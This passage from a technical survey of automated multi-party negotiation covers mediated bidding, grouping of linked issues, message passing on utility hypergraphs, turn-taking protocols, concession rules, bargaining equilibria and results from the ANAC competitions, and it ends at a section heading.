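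The mediator can still miss good deals, and a negotiation can fail even though the bids contain a deal that every party would sign. If 14 agents send 50 bids each, there are about 6 × 10²³ combinations, and a mediator that examines a few million of them leaves almost all of them unchecked. The search succeeds only if overlaps are common or the quality factor is a good guide to where they are.

Wide bids and long lists of bids also disclose more. If privacy loss is measured by counting every contract whose utility a party has revealed, the party in the earlier example loses at most 3,200 units of privacy with its narrow bids and up to 204,800, a fifth of the contract space, with its wide ones. The extra bids still increase expected utility under the formula, because any extra bid above the reservation value raises the chance of a deal. The formula doesn't include the harm that the disclosed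 information could do in a later negotiation.

### Narrowing the space in phases

Agents can compute and disclose less if they don't have to search the whole contract space in detail. Hattori, Klein and Ito (2007), in *A Multi-Phase Protocol for Negotiation with Interdependent Issues*, describe a protocol in which the agents and the mediator narrow the set of possible agreements over several phases. They describe the key difficulty as finding good agreements without requiring agents to reveal an unrealistic amount of information. Their protocol outperformed existing methods in large nonlinear utility spaces and was computationally feasible with up to ten agents.

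The formula for the chance of a deal helps explain why narrowing works. Four parties that each covered 3,200 contracts out of a million had a 0.01% chance of a deal. If an earlier phase had established that all four were interested in the same five values on each of the six issues, only 15,625 contracts would remain. If the parties placed their 3,200 contracts inside that region, each would cover about a fifth of it, and a deal would be almost certain. The number of detailed bids they disclosed would not increase, though they would also have disclosed which broad region interests them.

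Bidding for regions can lead the parties to discard the best contract early. A region may look unattractive because most of its contracts are poor, yet still contain one narrow peak that would suit everybody. Rugged utility functions have many such peaks, so early mistakes are most likely in the negotiations that most need narrowing. A protocol can reduce the risk by keeping several regions open for longer, but this requires more bids and more computation.

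### Letting representatives negotiate first

Another way to keep the number of combinations manageable is to have fewer bidders. In the protocol that Fujita and colleagues introduced in 2008, the mediator selects a few agents as representatives, based on how much private information they are willing to reveal. The representatives look for agreements among themselves, and the mediator then asks the other agents whether they accept them. If they don't, the process continues for further rounds. Fujita, Ito and Klein develop the approach further in *Representative-based Protocol for Multiple Interdependent Issue Negotiation Problems*.

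With two representatives, the limit of 6.4 million combinations allows each of them 2,530 bids, regardless of the group's size. In the original protocol, five agents could send only 23 bids each. The other agents don't have to send bids, so they reveal only whether they accept particular proposals. Fujita and colleagues found that the protocol failed less often than earlier ones and scaled better as the number of agents grew.

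Part of the improvement probably comes from how the other agents respond. An agent's bids cover only the regions it found and had room to report, but it would accept many contracts outside them. When the mediator asks about a specific contract, the agent can compare the contract's utility with its reservation value and accept the contract even if its own search missed it.

The other agents can still refuse, and a refusal becomes more likely as their number grows. If each agent independently accepted 30% of the representatives' proposals, three agents would all accept about one proposal in 37, but eight would all accept only about one in 15,000. Representatives who propose contracts near their own peaks could therefore go through many rounds without success. It matters, then, whether the mediator picks representatives whose interests resemble those of the other agents, and an agent's willingness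 to disclose information doesn't guarantee this resemblance.

The representatives gain an advantage in return for their disclosure, because the others can reject a proposal but can't make their own. The arrangement does little to help with large numbers of issues, since each additional issue multiplies the number of contracts the representatives have to search. Fujita and colleagues therefore looked for ways to divide the issues into groups.

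## Splitting a negotiation into groups of linked issues

A negotiation over fifty yes/no issues has about 10¹⁵ possible contracts. Splitting it into ten separate negotiations of five issues leaves only 32 possible outcomes in each, or 320 in all. Real contracts rarely divide so neatly, because an issue in one group may affect the value of an issue in another. A mediator therefore needs to know which issues are linked to split a negotiation.

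A *dependency graph* shows which issues are linked. Each issue is a node, and an edge joins two issues if a term or constraint in a party's utility function covers both. (In the earlier graph for finding one party's best contract, the nodes were constraints.) An ordinary edge joins only two nodes, so a constraint on three issues needs a *hyper-edge*, which can join any number of nodes. A graph with hyper-edges is a *hypergraph*. The joint graph of several parties contains every edge that appears in at least one party's graph.

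### Fixing a few issues to separate the rest

A *cut set* is a set of issues whose removal leaves separate groups with no edges between them. Suppose the bicycle firms are negotiating eight yes/no issues. Four concern production, such as whether the assembler adds a night shift, and three concern sales, such as whether the retailer runs a spring promotion. No production issue affects the value of a sales issue, but both kinds depend on the eighth issue, whether the batteries arrive in March or May. The delivery date alone is then a cut set.

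Robu and Klein use cut sets to find the contract with the highest social welfare:

1. The mediator fixes the cut issues at one combination of values.
2. It finds the best choices for each group separately, given those values.
3. It adds up the groups' best totals.
4. It repeats this for every other combination of the cut issues and keeps the highest sum.

With March delivery, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to settle production and 2³ = 8 ways to settle sales. May delivery requires the same work again, so the mediator makes 2 × (16 + 8) = 48 evaluations instead of 2⁸ = 256. It might find these totals:

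| Delivery | Best production total | Best sales total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 90 | 70 | 160 |
| May | 110 | 35 | 145 |

Negotiating production separately would have led to May, but March is better overall. Every dependency lies inside a group or involves a cut issue, so the method accounts for all of them and always finds the highest sum, whereas annealing and bidding can miss it.

With c cut issues and groups of p₁, p₂, …, pₘ issues, the number of evaluations is

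2ᶜ × (2^p₁ + 2^p₂ + … + 2^pₘ)

A good split has few cut issues and no large groups. In an example from Robu and Klein, 100 issues form five groups of 20 with six cut issues, and the number of evaluations falls from about 10³⁰ to about 3 × 10⁸. Splitting also works for issues with more than two values. If each of the bicycle firms' eight issues had ten values, the mediator would need 10 × (10,000 + 1,000) = 110,000 evaluations instead of 100 million.

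### Groups that ignore the weaker links

Fujita, Ito and Klein (2010) used a rougher method that puts every issue into exactly one group and ignores any link between groups. In a test with four agents, reported in *An Approach to Scalable Multi-issue Negotiation*, the optimality rate fell rapidly as the number of issues grew when each issue was settled in isolation. The mediator therefore tries to keep the strongest links inside the groups.

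Each agent first goes through its constraints and gives every pair of linked issues a weight. Suppose an agent has a constraint on issues 1 and 3 worth 20 points, one on issues 2, 3 and 4 worth 40, and one on all four issues worth 50. Three possible measures give these weights:

| Measure | Issues 1 and 3 | Issues 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of constraints that cover both | 2 | 2 |
| Number of issues in those constraints, added up | 6 | 7 |
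| Points for those constraints, added up | 70 | 90 |

A fourth measure multiplies the last two after putting them on a common scale. The agents send their weighted graphs to the mediator, which adds the weights. The mediator then uses simulated annealing to look for the division of issues into a preset number of groups that keeps the most weight inside the groups.

The agents next produce bids for whole contracts, as in the protocol of Ito and colleagues, and split each bid into one sub-bid per group. The mediator finds the best overlap in each group and joins the results into one contract. Overlaps are easier to find this way because each sub-bid covers fewer issues. For example, if two agents' ranges for any one issue overlap 60% of the time, independently of the other issues, two bids on nine issues overlap 1% of the time and two sub-bids on three issues overlap 22%.

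The weak point is that agents give each sub-bid the utility of the whole bid it came from. If the engine and the carburettor of the earlier car example end up in different groups, an agent's bid for both new parts, worth 10, becomes two sub-bids worth 10 each. Its bid for both old parts becomes two sub-bids worth 5 each. Another agent's bids may then lead the mediator to pair the new engine with the old carburettor, a combination worth nothing.

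*Interdependency Rate and Scalable Protocol for Multiple Interdependent Issues Negotiation* (Fujita, Ito and Klein, 2010) states that the protocol can find the best contract if no dependency crosses between groups. Each agent must also have found the right bids. Suppose an agent has one bid worth 40 points for the issues in group 1 and 5 for those in group 2, and another worth 10 and 30. The totals are 45 and 40, so the first bid's sub-bid for group 2 looks better, although it is worth 25 points less. The error would disappear if the agent had also found the contract worth 40 + 30 = 70, but the agents run only short searches for nearby peaks and may miss it.

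### What grouping gains and loses

The main aim of grouping issues was to reduce the high failure rates of earlier bidding protocols, as Fujita, Ito and Klein (2011) explain in *Scalable and Efficient Protocols by Grouping Issues in Multiple Interdependent-Issue Negotiations*. In the 2010 experiments, three groups were enough to do this. Fujita and colleagues found that grouping failed much less often than basic bidding, and about as rarely as bidding with the quality factor. With many issues, grouping also produced better agreements than bidding with the quality factor.

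Basic bidding had the highest optimality rate in two of the test settings but produced no agreements in another. The optimality rates cover only successful negotiations.

The measure that combined points with the number of issues led to significantly better agreements than counting constraints. This result may not hold for other utility functions, because these tests, like those described earlier, gave more points to constraints on many issues.

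The number of groups matters more. With four agents, more groups led to fewer failures but lower optimality, because smaller groups are easier to settle but separate more linked issues. *A Consensus Mechanism based on Adjustment of Issue-Groups for Multi-issue Negotiation* (Fujita, Ito and colleagues, 2010) proposes adjusting the number of groups instead of fixing it in advance.

### Letting each agent propose the groups

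In a later version, the agents send only their groupings, without the weights, which discloses less. Each agent finds its groups with the Girvan–Newman algorithm, which repeatedly removes the edge that lies on the largest number of shortest paths between nodes. Edges between clusters lie on many such paths, so removing them splits the graph into clusters.

The mediator merges any groups that share an issue. In *The Effect of Grouping Issues in Multiple Interdependent Issues Negotiation*, Fujita, Ito and Klein (2011) give an example with seven issues, numbered 0 to 6. Agent 1 proposes {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {0, 6}. Agent 2 proposes {1, 2, 6}, {3, 4}, {0} and {5}. Issue 6 connects agent 1's {0, 6} to agent 2's {1, 2, 6}, so the final groups are {0, 1, 2, 6} and {3, 4, 5}. The mediator then revises a draft for each group separately, using strong and weak votes and an annealing rule like the one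 described earlier.

An earlier test by Fujita and colleagues gave this method 500 steps for every group but an ungrouped search only 500 steps in total. The 2011 test was fairer. It allowed 50 steps per group and 500 for the ungrouped search, so the totals are equal if there are ten groups. Grouping still reached a higher optimality rate when agents voted honestly, and its advantage was larger when the links between clusters were sparse.

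The test favoured grouping in two ways. The utility functions had ten built-in clusters for the algorithm to find, and 500 steps is very few for an ungrouped search. With 50 issues of ten values each, the mediator would propose a change to each issue only about ten times. A longer ungrouped search might narrow the gap, since it can account for links between issues that grouping ignores.

Fujita and colleagues also measured the share of the total link weight that stayed inside the final groups. This share was higher with 20 agents than with 3 because more proposals lead to more merging, and therefore to fewer and larger groups. In the extreme case, a single group of all the issues would keep every link but save no work. Fujita and colleagues instead interpret the higher share as protection against bad groupings by individual agents.

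Merging can reach that point quickly. If two agents each divided 50 issues into ten random groups of five, the merged result would almost certainly be one group of 50. The method therefore depends on the agents linking largely the same issues. Two departments of one company might do this, but a manufacturer and a retailer could care about a delivery date for quite different reasons and so link it to different issues.

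### Passing messages between issues and constraints

Hadfi and Ito (2014), in *Addressing Complexity in Multi-Issue Negotiation via Utility Hypergraphs*, keep all the links and search the hypergraph directly. Their method is a variant of *Max-Sum*, an algorithm in which neighbouring nodes exchange lists of numbers. Issues and constraints are both nodes, and each constraint is connected to the issues it covers. The messages follow two rules:

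- An issue's message to a constraint gives, for each of its values, the sum of the messages from its other constraints.
- A constraint's message to an issue gives, for each value of that issue, the highest total the constraint can reach by varying its other issues. The total includes its own points and the messages from those other issues.

Suppose the retailer gets 60 points for March delivery at €300, 50 points for May delivery with premium cells and 20 points for any delivery in May. The delivery date receives these messages:

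| Constraint | March | May |
|---|---|---|
| March at €300 | 60 | 0 |
| May with premium cells | 0 | 50 |
| May | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 70 |

May is the better date, although the largest single constraint requires March. The same method settles the quality of the cells. The date's message to the 50-point constraint, which comes from the other two constraints, is 60 for March and 20 for May. The best total is 50 + 20 = 70 with premium cells and 60 with standard cells, so the retailer should ask for premium cells in May.

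Max-Sum always gives the right answer if the graph has no loops. In a loop, a message can return to the issue it came from, and the algorithm then counts the same points twice. For this reason, *Non-Linear Coordination Graphs* (2022), which applies Max-Sum to teams of learning agents, describes its results as near-optimal.

The amount of computation depends mainly on how many issues each constraint covers. Calculating one message for a constraint on five issues with ten values each may require checking 100,000 combinations, and adding a hundred unrelated issues to the contract wouldn't change this number. Hadfi (2015), in *Utility Hyper-graphs for Complex Decision Making*, notes that 100 issues with only single-issue constraints are easier than ten issues with pairwise constraints.

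In Hadfi's experiments with ten issues, updating every node in turn found better contracts than simulated annealing but took much longer. With 40 issues and up to 100 constraints, updating nodes in random order was better than annealing and faster on average. In *Low-Complexity Exploration in Utility Hypergraphs* (2015), Hadfi and Ito reduced the computation further by concentrating on the nodes with the most connections. In Hadfi's test with 100 issues and 100 constraints, this gave contracts of the same utility in far less time.

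These tests compare contracts for a single agent, so they show that message passing can help an agent prepare its bids. To reach an agreement, Hadfi added a mediator that combined the bids of 100 agents over ten issues, for instance by taking a central point among them. With three of the four combination rules, the agreement gave the agents a higher total utility than the contracts they had each considered best for themselves.

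Hadfi presents this as a benefit of mediation, but it also means that some agents must have missed much better contracts in their own searches, even with only ten issues, because no agreement can be worth more to an agent than its true favourite.

A mediator could in principle search directly for the highest social welfare by passing messages through the joint hypergraph of all the parties. It would still need to check that everyone accepts the result because, as Fujita and colleagues point out, standard optimizers for such problems maximize the total weight of satisfied constraints but don't ensure that every agent has at least one of its own satisfied.

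### How the pattern of links changes the cost

Robu and Klein tested the cut-set method in 2025 on randomly generated graphs with 50 yes/no issues and 50 links. In *scale-free* graphs, a few issues have many links and most have only one or two. In *small-world* graphs, most links join near neighbours and a few reach further away. In random graphs, every pair of issues is equally likely to be linked. A query is one request for the utility of a contract:

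| Type of graph | Average number of queries | Cut issues |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-free | 60,669 | 2–4 |
| Small-world | 142,336 | 4–5 |
| Random | 806,912 | 8–10 |

All three averages are far smaller than the 10¹⁵ possible contracts, but random graphs need about 13 times as many queries as scale-free ones with the same number of links. Scale-free graphs are easier because fixing one well-connected issue removes many links at once. In the extreme case, 49 issues depend only on one central issue. Fixing it leaves 49 groups of one issue each, so the mediator needs 2 × 49 × 2 = 196 evaluations.

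Finding a good cut set is a hard problem, but engineers have long had to solve it to divide up electronic circuits. Robu and Klein use hMETIS, an existing program for this purpose. The user must choose the number of groups. With 1,000 issues, about 40 groups of 25 took the least computation. With fewer groups, each one was too large to search, and more groups needed too many cut issues.

Robu and Klein ran complete negotiations only up to 200 issues, and calculated the results for 500, 1,000 and 2,000 from the formula. Their own figures cast doubt on their claim that the method can handle thousands or even tens of thousands of issues if the graph is scale-free. They report that about 2.5% of the issues in large scale-free graphs belong to the cut set. With 200 issues, the cut set has 5 issues and 32 combinations. With 2,000, it has 50 issues and about 10¹⁵ combinations, and with 10,000, it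 has 250 issues and about 10⁷⁵ combinations. Checking that many combinations is infeasible, even though it is still vastly faster than checking every contract.

A more refined method could avoid much of this work. If a group is linked to only three of the 50 cut issues, the mediator can solve it once for each of the 8 combinations of those three and reuse the answers. It would still have to search for the best combination of cut issues, perhaps by splitting them into groups too. Robu and Klein mention that a recursive procedure could reduce the computation significantly, but they don't use one in their estimates.

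### Asking for values or for comparisons

The queries in the table are value queries. Robu and Klein's tests needed 4 to 5.5 times as many comparison queries, which ask only which of two contracts is better. For 50 issues on a scale-free graph, that would mean roughly 250,000 to 330,000 questions, which a software agent could answer but its owner couldn't.

The two kinds of query also lead to different results. When the mediator asks for values, it finds the contract with the highest sum of utilities, which Robu and Klein mostly call "Pareto-optimal". The term is justified in their model, which includes a payment between the parties. If the parties can pay each other any amount, they can choose the contract with the highest sum and compensate anyone who preferred another. Without payments, many other contracts can be Pareto-optimal too. In the original bicycle example, "March, €350, standard"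 is one of them, although its sum is 195 and the highest is 205.

Comparisons don't show how much one party gains relative to another's loss, so the mediator can't use them to find the contract with the highest total utility. It instead looks for all the Pareto-optimal contracts. Within each group, it ranks the options for both agents and discards any option that is worse for both than some other. It then has to combine the remaining options across groups and compare the resulting contracts, because some of them may still be worse for both agents than another contract, as "May, €350, premium" was in the bicycle example.

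Combining the parts can be expensive. If each of ten groups has five options left, there are almost ten million ways to combine them.

### What the mediator has to know

Splitting a negotiation helps only if the dependencies between issues are sparse. The influence matrices of Klein and colleagues link practically every pair of issues, so no small cut set would separate them, and the cut-set method would be little better than checking every contract. A single constraint on 20 issues also links all 20 to each other. Robu and Klein consider such dense graphs highly unlikely in real life, but they offer no measurements of real preferences to support this. They also think that density probably matters more than the number of issues.

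The mediator also needs the graph before it can start, and Robu and Klein's mediator begins with the joint graph of both agents. Sharing the graph discloses a lot, because someone who knows it needs very few questions to learn the rest of an agent's utility function. A function with 50 yes/no issues and 50 linked pairs has only 100 weights, plus a constant. The mediator could recover all of them by asking for the utility of 101 contracts: one with no clauses, one for each single clause and one for each linked pair. It could then work out the other 60,000 answers itself.

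Robu and Klein contrast their approach with auctions in which bidders reveal all their preferences at once. The difference is smaller than it seems with value queries, because the answers Robu and Klein count contain enough information to reconstruct both utility functions. Comparison queries reveal less, because the answers never show how strong a preference is.

### More parties, more links

All of Robu and Klein's tests used two agents. They expect additional agents to increase the cost but not to change the speed-up very much. That depends on whether the agents have the same links. Suppose each party has 50 links of its own among 50 issues, chosen at random and independently of the others. The joint graph then fills up quickly:

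| Parties | Different links in the joint graph | Average links per issue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2 |
| 2 | 98 | 4 |
| 5 | 230 | 9 |
| 10 | 417 | 17 |

With ten parties, the graph contains a third of all possible links and is very unlikely to have a small cut set. Scale-free preferences don't necessarily avoid the problem, because the parties may care most about different issues. If each of ten parties had three well-connected issues of its own, the mediator might have to fix 30 issues and go through a billion combinations.

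The joint graph stays sparse when the links come from facts that affect everyone. In the Wi-Fi problem described earlier, for example, adding another provider doesn't create new interference between the existing access points. For negotiations among very many agents, such as ride-sharing, Robu and Klein suggest grouping agents into coalitions as well as grouping issues.

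## Turn-taking protocols without a mediator

Nearly all the protocols described so far need a mediator that the parties trust with their votes, their bids or a graph of their linked issues. In a turn-taking protocol, the parties make offers directly to each other. Most turn-taking protocols for more than two parties extend the two-party *alternating offers protocol*.

### Stacked alternating offers

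In the *Stacked Alternating Offers Protocol* (SAOP), the parties take turns in a fixed order, and every party sees every move. On its turn, a party can accept the last offer, make a counter-offer or walk away. A counter-offer cancels every acceptance of the previous offer. The talks fail if anyone walks away or time runs out.

Suppose the three bicycle firms take turns in the order maker, assembler, retailer. The maker offers "March, €350, standard", worth 85 points to the maker, 50 to the assembler and 60 to the retailer. The assembler accepts. The retailer instead offers "March, €300, standard", worth 50, 70 and 70, so the assembler's acceptance no longer counts. The maker accepts because 50 points is above its reservation value of 30. The assembler accepts too, and the contract binds all three.

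In *Evaluating Multiparty Multilateral Turn-Taking Negotiation Protocols*, Festen (2018) describes the rules as biased because the first party can steer the talks and the last has more information when it decides. For example, the assembler settled for 50 points when 70 were available because it had to answer before it knew what the retailer would offer. Festen accepts this bias to keep the protocol simple.

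### An offer from everyone, then a vote

A second protocol gives every party the same information before it decides. Festen calls it the *Alternating Multi-offer Consensus Protocol* (AMCP), but it appears as the Alternating Multiple Offers Protocol (AMOP) in the 2017 article by Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues.

Every party makes one offer at the start of each round. The parties then vote on the offers in the order in which they were made, and the first offer that everyone accepts becomes the agreement. If no offer is accepted by everyone, a new round begins. Nobody can walk away, so a party that wants no deal has to vote against every offer until the deadline.

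Suppose the maker offers "March, €350, standard", the assembler offers "March, €300, premium" and the retailer offers "March, €300, standard". If each firm accepts anything worth at least 50 points, the maker's offer wins the first vote and the talks end before the firms can vote on the retailer's offer, which would also have passed. The assembler and the retailer have already seen the retailer's offer and know that it would give them 70 points each, so they can vote down the maker's offer and wait for the vote on the retailer's.

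Collecting the extra information takes more turns. With n parties, each offer under AMCP takes n + 1 turns, one to make it and n to vote on it. Under SAOP, another offer replaces a rejected one after 1 to n − 1 turns. With three parties, that is four turns under AMCP and one or two under SAOP.

### Two comparisons with opposite results

Festen and his co-authors compared the protocols twice, with opposite results. Each test had three agents and a three-minute deadline. Each agent's utility ranged from 0 to 1, so their total utility could not exceed 3.

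| | Aydoğan and colleagues | Festen |
|---|---|---|
| Possible contracts | 216 to 2,304 | 655,360 |
| Issues | Independent | Dependent on each other |
| Agents | One simple strategy | Three top competition agents |
| Better protocol | SAOP | AMCP |
| Difference in the sum of utilities | 0.06 to 0.35 | 0.006 |

In the 2017 test, all the agents aimed for a utility of 1 − √t, where t is the share of the time that has passed, and offered arbitrary contracts within 0.05 of that target. SAOP produced a higher sum and product of utilities in all ten scenarios, and its lead was generally larger when the parties' interests were more compatible.

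Aydoğan and colleagues suggest that voting took so much time that the agents lowered their targets before finding good contracts. The round counts support this, since SAOP allowed about 15,000 rounds before the deadline and AMCP about 3,000. While the target fell from 0.90 to 0.85, each agent could therefore make only about 37 offers under AMCP, but between 90 and 190 under SAOP. A test with a fixed number of rounds would show whether AMCP has any other disadvantage, but Aydoğan and colleagues left that for future work.

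Festen's thesis used a harder scenario, with eight linked issues about railways, and ran 999 negotiations under each protocol, all of which ended in agreement. Festen expected AMCP to do better only for the worst-off party, but it also came slightly closer to the ideal on the sum and the product of utilities. Festen concludes that the agents "prefer" the more complex protocol, but "prefer" here means only that they scored better with it, since they never chose between the two.

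Agents needed a median of 48 offers to agree under AMCP and 125 under SAOP, although they made about 3.3 times as many offers per second under SAOP. AMCP outperformed SAOP even though the agents' designers had written them for SAOP.

Still, a gain of 0.006 on a scale of 3 is too small to matter much in practice. Festen reports that the differences are statistically significant, but gives only the average absolute value of the paired differences, which would be above zero even if neither protocol were better. Festen also expects that other agents could reverse the result. The two studies suggest that the choice of protocol matters for simple agents that concede as time passes, and makes little difference to stronger ones.

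### What counts as a concession

SAOP and AMCP control when a party may make an offer but not what it may offer, so a party can repeat its favourite contract until the deadline. The *monotonic concession protocol* limits this. All parties make proposals at the same time, and in each later round a party must either concede or repeat its last proposal. The talks succeed when every other party values one party's proposal at least as much as its own current proposal. They fail if nobody concedes in a round.

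With two parties, a concession is a new proposal that the other party likes better. With three, a proposal can please one opponent and hurt the other. Endriss therefore compares seven definitions:

| Type of concession | What the new proposal must do | Can all parties be unable to concede? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Help every other party | Yes |
| Pareto | Help at least one other party and hurt none | See below |
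| Weak | Help at least one other party | No |
| Utilitarian | Raise the sum of the others' utilities | No |
| Egalitarian | Raise the lowest utility among the others | Yes |
| Nash | Raise the product of the others' utilities | Only if a contract can be worth 0 to a party |
| Egocentric | Be worse for the proposer | No |

The definition of a concession can determine who has to give way. Four of the bicycle firms' eight contracts leave every firm above its reservation value. Among these, the assembler and the retailer both like "March, €350, premium" best, while the maker prefers "March, €350, standard". Suppose the assembler wants to move to "March, €300, standard". This would raise the maker's gain over no agreement from 5 to 20 points but lower the retailer's from 70 to 50. The move meets the weak, egalitarian, Nash and egocentric definitions of a concession. It fails the utilitarian definition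 because the others' total gain falls from 75 to 70, and the strong and Pareto definitions because the retailer's gain falls.

Under the strong or Pareto definition, neither the assembler nor the retailer can concede, since any move by either towards the maker hurts the other. The definitions are meant to make concessions generous to everyone, but here they protect these two allies from having to concede. Only the maker can concede, and if it keeps doing so, it ends up with "March, €350, premium" and a gain of 5 points.

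Weak concessions avoid this, but the talks may never end, because a party can alternate between a proposal that pleases one opponent and one that pleases the other. The other six definitions guarantee that the talks end when the number of contracts is finite.

The parties also need to check that a concession is real. With two parties this is easy, since each knows whether the new offer is better for itself. With more than two, only strong concessions are as easy to check, because any party that hasn't gained can object. Weak and Pareto concessions require the parties to tell each other honestly whether they gained. If a concession is defined by the sum or product of the parties' utilities, nobody can check it without knowing the others' utility functions.

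Endriss originally claimed that Pareto concessions can leave everyone unable to move. Endriss, in *Errata*, later withdrew the example behind this claim and called the question open. A small example is enough to settle it, if parties may open with any proposal they like:

| | Contract A | Contract B | Contract C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Party 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Party 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

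Suppose party 1 proposes A, party 2 proposes B and party 3 proposes C. Each proposal gives one of the other parties less than that party's own proposal would, so there is no agreement. If party 1 moves to B or C, party 3 is worse off. If party 2 moves, party 1 is worse off, and if party 3 moves, party 2 is worse off. The example depends on each party opening with its second choice. If they had all opened with their favourites, party 1 could have moved from B to C, which would help parties 2 and 3.

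A good strategy is also harder to find with three parties. For two parties, Frederik Zeuthen proposed that the one with less to lose from conceding, relative to what it would lose if the talks failed, should concede next. This leads to the contract with the highest Nash product. Under the equivalent rule for larger groups, the party whose proposal has the lowest Nash product concedes. Endriss gives an example in which everyone accepts a proposal with a product of 45, although the other two proposals each have a product of 80.

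### Why almost any agreement can be an equilibrium

Game theorists have studied what fully rational parties would do if they took turns making offers. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two players divide a sum of money that loses value with each round that passes without agreement. The model has only one *subgame perfect equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone, even after an unexpected move. In this equilibrium the players agree at once, and they split the money almost equally if it loses little value each round.

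This prediction fails with three players. Avner Shaked showed in 1986 that every possible division can be an equilibrium if the players are patient enough, according to Okbay (2012) in *One–Memory in Multiperson Bargaining*. Torstensson (2005), in *An n-person Rubinstein bargaining game*, credits Herrero with a similar result in 1985.

To illustrate Shaked's argument, suppose a maker, an assembler and a retailer are dividing €100, all three must agree, and each round of delay reduces the value by 10%. They expect the maker to get €80 and the other two €10 each. When its turn comes, the assembler could propose €40 for the maker and €30 each for itself and the retailer. But suppose everyone also expects that if a firm asks for more than its expected share, it will be punished by having the whole €100 go in the next round to one of the other firms it offered less than half. Here that firm is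 the maker. €100 in the next round is worth €90 to the maker now, so it rejects €40 and the assembler gets nothing. The assembler therefore does better to settle for €10.

The same expectation makes the punishment credible. If the retailer has to propose next, it might offer the maker €95 and keep €5. But the assembler would get nothing, so it would refuse and expect to be offered the whole €100 next. The punishment always works with three parties, because if the proposer keeps anything, the other two share less than €100 and at least one of them gets less than €50.

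With two parties, the punishment isn't credible. A proposer can always keep €9 and offer the other party €91, which is more than the €90 that the whole sum would be worth a round later.

One way to restore a unique prediction is to assume *stationary* strategies, which ignore past moves and so rule out punishments. In the example, the first proposer would then get about €37, the second €33 and the third €30, and the shares approach one third each as the loss from delay shrinks. *Multilateral non-cooperative bargaining in a general utility space* describes stationarity as a way around the vast number of equilibria, but adds that with three or more players the outcome can depend on what they are dividing. In *Delay, multiplicity, and non-existence of equilibrium in unanimity bargaining games*, Britz, Herings and Predtetchinski find that pure stationary equilibria in a broader class of games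 may involve delay or not exist.

Other researchers change the rules instead. In *Multilateral Bargaining*, Krishna and Serrano (1996) let each party that accepts its share leave with it while the others continue, which gives a unique equilibrium. One party's refusal can then no longer undo a deal that another has accepted. *Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining and the Nash Bargaining Solution* gets a unique result from a series of two-party sessions, each ending with one party leaving with an agreed share. However, Baliga and Serrano (2001), in *Multilateral Negotiations with Private Side-Deals*, found that there are again several equilibria if the parties responding to an offer learn only their own shares.

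Letting parties leave early works better when they are dividing money than when they are negotiating a contract. A firm can leave with €30, but the assembler can't leave with March delivery while the maker and the retailer are still negotiating the date. So for a contract that binds everyone, the theory is little help in predicting which agreement rational parties would reach, unless they ignore what happened earlier in the negotiation.

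### The three-party competitions

Most evidence on how turn-taking agents behave comes from the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which began in 2010. From 2015 to 2018, its main contests had agents negotiate in groups of three under SAOP, with private utility functions and a 180-second limit. Stern, Kraus and Sarne (2022), in *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation*, collected 63 of the agents from those four years.

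Stern and colleagues assume, as in those contests, that utilities are additive and that an agent can go through every possible contract in about a minute. Their agent, HerbT+, depends on this. It learns from each opponent's offers and replies which contracts that opponent will probably accept, then scores every contract to choose its next offer. An early version won the 2018 prize for social welfare. But six of the seven test domains had no more than 320 contracts, and the largest had 65,536.

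They argue that most real negotiations are small enough for this approach. Choosing a restaurant or agreeing the terms of a job may be, but the contracts that Klein and colleagues had in mind, with tens or hundreds of issues, are not.

### MiCRO with three parties

The success of a very simple strategy called MiCRO ("minimal concession in reply to new offers") also suggests that the competition's scenarios are easy. A MiCRO agent doesn't try to learn what its opponent wants. It ranks all contracts from best to worst and opens with the best. It proposes the next contract on its list only if its opponent has made at least as many different offers as it has. Otherwise it repeats an old offer. It accepts any offer at least as good as the worst contract it is currently willing to propose, and never goes below its reservation value.

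Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues extended MiCRO to three parties in October 2025. In their version, each agent matches the opponent that has made the fewest different offers. An agent that matches the opponent with the most offers is easy to exploit, because two such agents would keep conceding to each other while a stubborn third party waited for a contract it liked. Matching the average has a similar weakness.

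This rule can produce a deadlock. Suppose the maker and the retailer have each made four different offers and the assembler has made three. The maker must wait for the assembler, so it repeats an old offer. The assembler is ready to make a new offer, but it prefers the maker's offer to its own and accepts it. The retailer rejects the maker's offer and, because the assembler's count is still three, repeats one of its own old offers. This could continue until the deadline. Counting accepted contracts the same way as proposed ones solves the problem, because the assembler's acceptance then raises its count to four and the other two can concede again.

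Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues tested the repaired version against the winners of three competitions, in ten scenarios from 2015. Every combination of three agents took part, including combinations with copies of the same agent. Utilities are out of 100, and the mean includes failed negotiations:

| Agent | Mean utility | Utility when it agreed | Share of talks with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 81.4 | 87.5 | 92.6% |
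| AgreeableAgent2018 (2018 winner) | 80.5 | 81.7 | 98.3% |
| PonPoko (2017 winner) | 79.6 | 88.1 | 89.6% |
| Atlas3 (2015 winner) | 75.8 | 76.5 | 99.0% |

MiCRO gets better terms than AgreeableAgent2018 but fails to reach agreement more often. Its lead of 0.9 points is about twice the standard error of the difference, and Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues warn that it may not be statistically significant. Even a tie would be remarkable, because MiCRO ignores its opponents' preferences.

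They also asked which strategy a party should choose if it knew what the other two were using. This table gives the average utility of the third agent, now on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Third agent | Against two MiCROs | Against two PonPokos | Against one of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 0.8369 | 0.7435 | 0.6313 |
| PonPoko | 0.6146 | 0.7460 | 0.6927 |
| AgreeableAgent2018 | 0.7165 | 0.7267 | 0.7005 |
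| Atlas3 | 0.7591 | 0.7091 | 0.6876 |

There are two *empirical equilibria*, combinations in which no party could have done better by switching alone to another of the four strategies. All three parties use MiCRO in the first, averaging 0.8369, and PonPoko in the second, averaging 0.7460. The first is stable by a wide margin, since the best alternative to MiCRO yields only 0.7591. The second depends on a difference of 0.0025 between PonPoko and MiCRO, which could easily be chance. When one opponent uses MiCRO and the other uses PonPoko, however, MiCRO does worst of the four strategies.

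### Ranking a space too large to list

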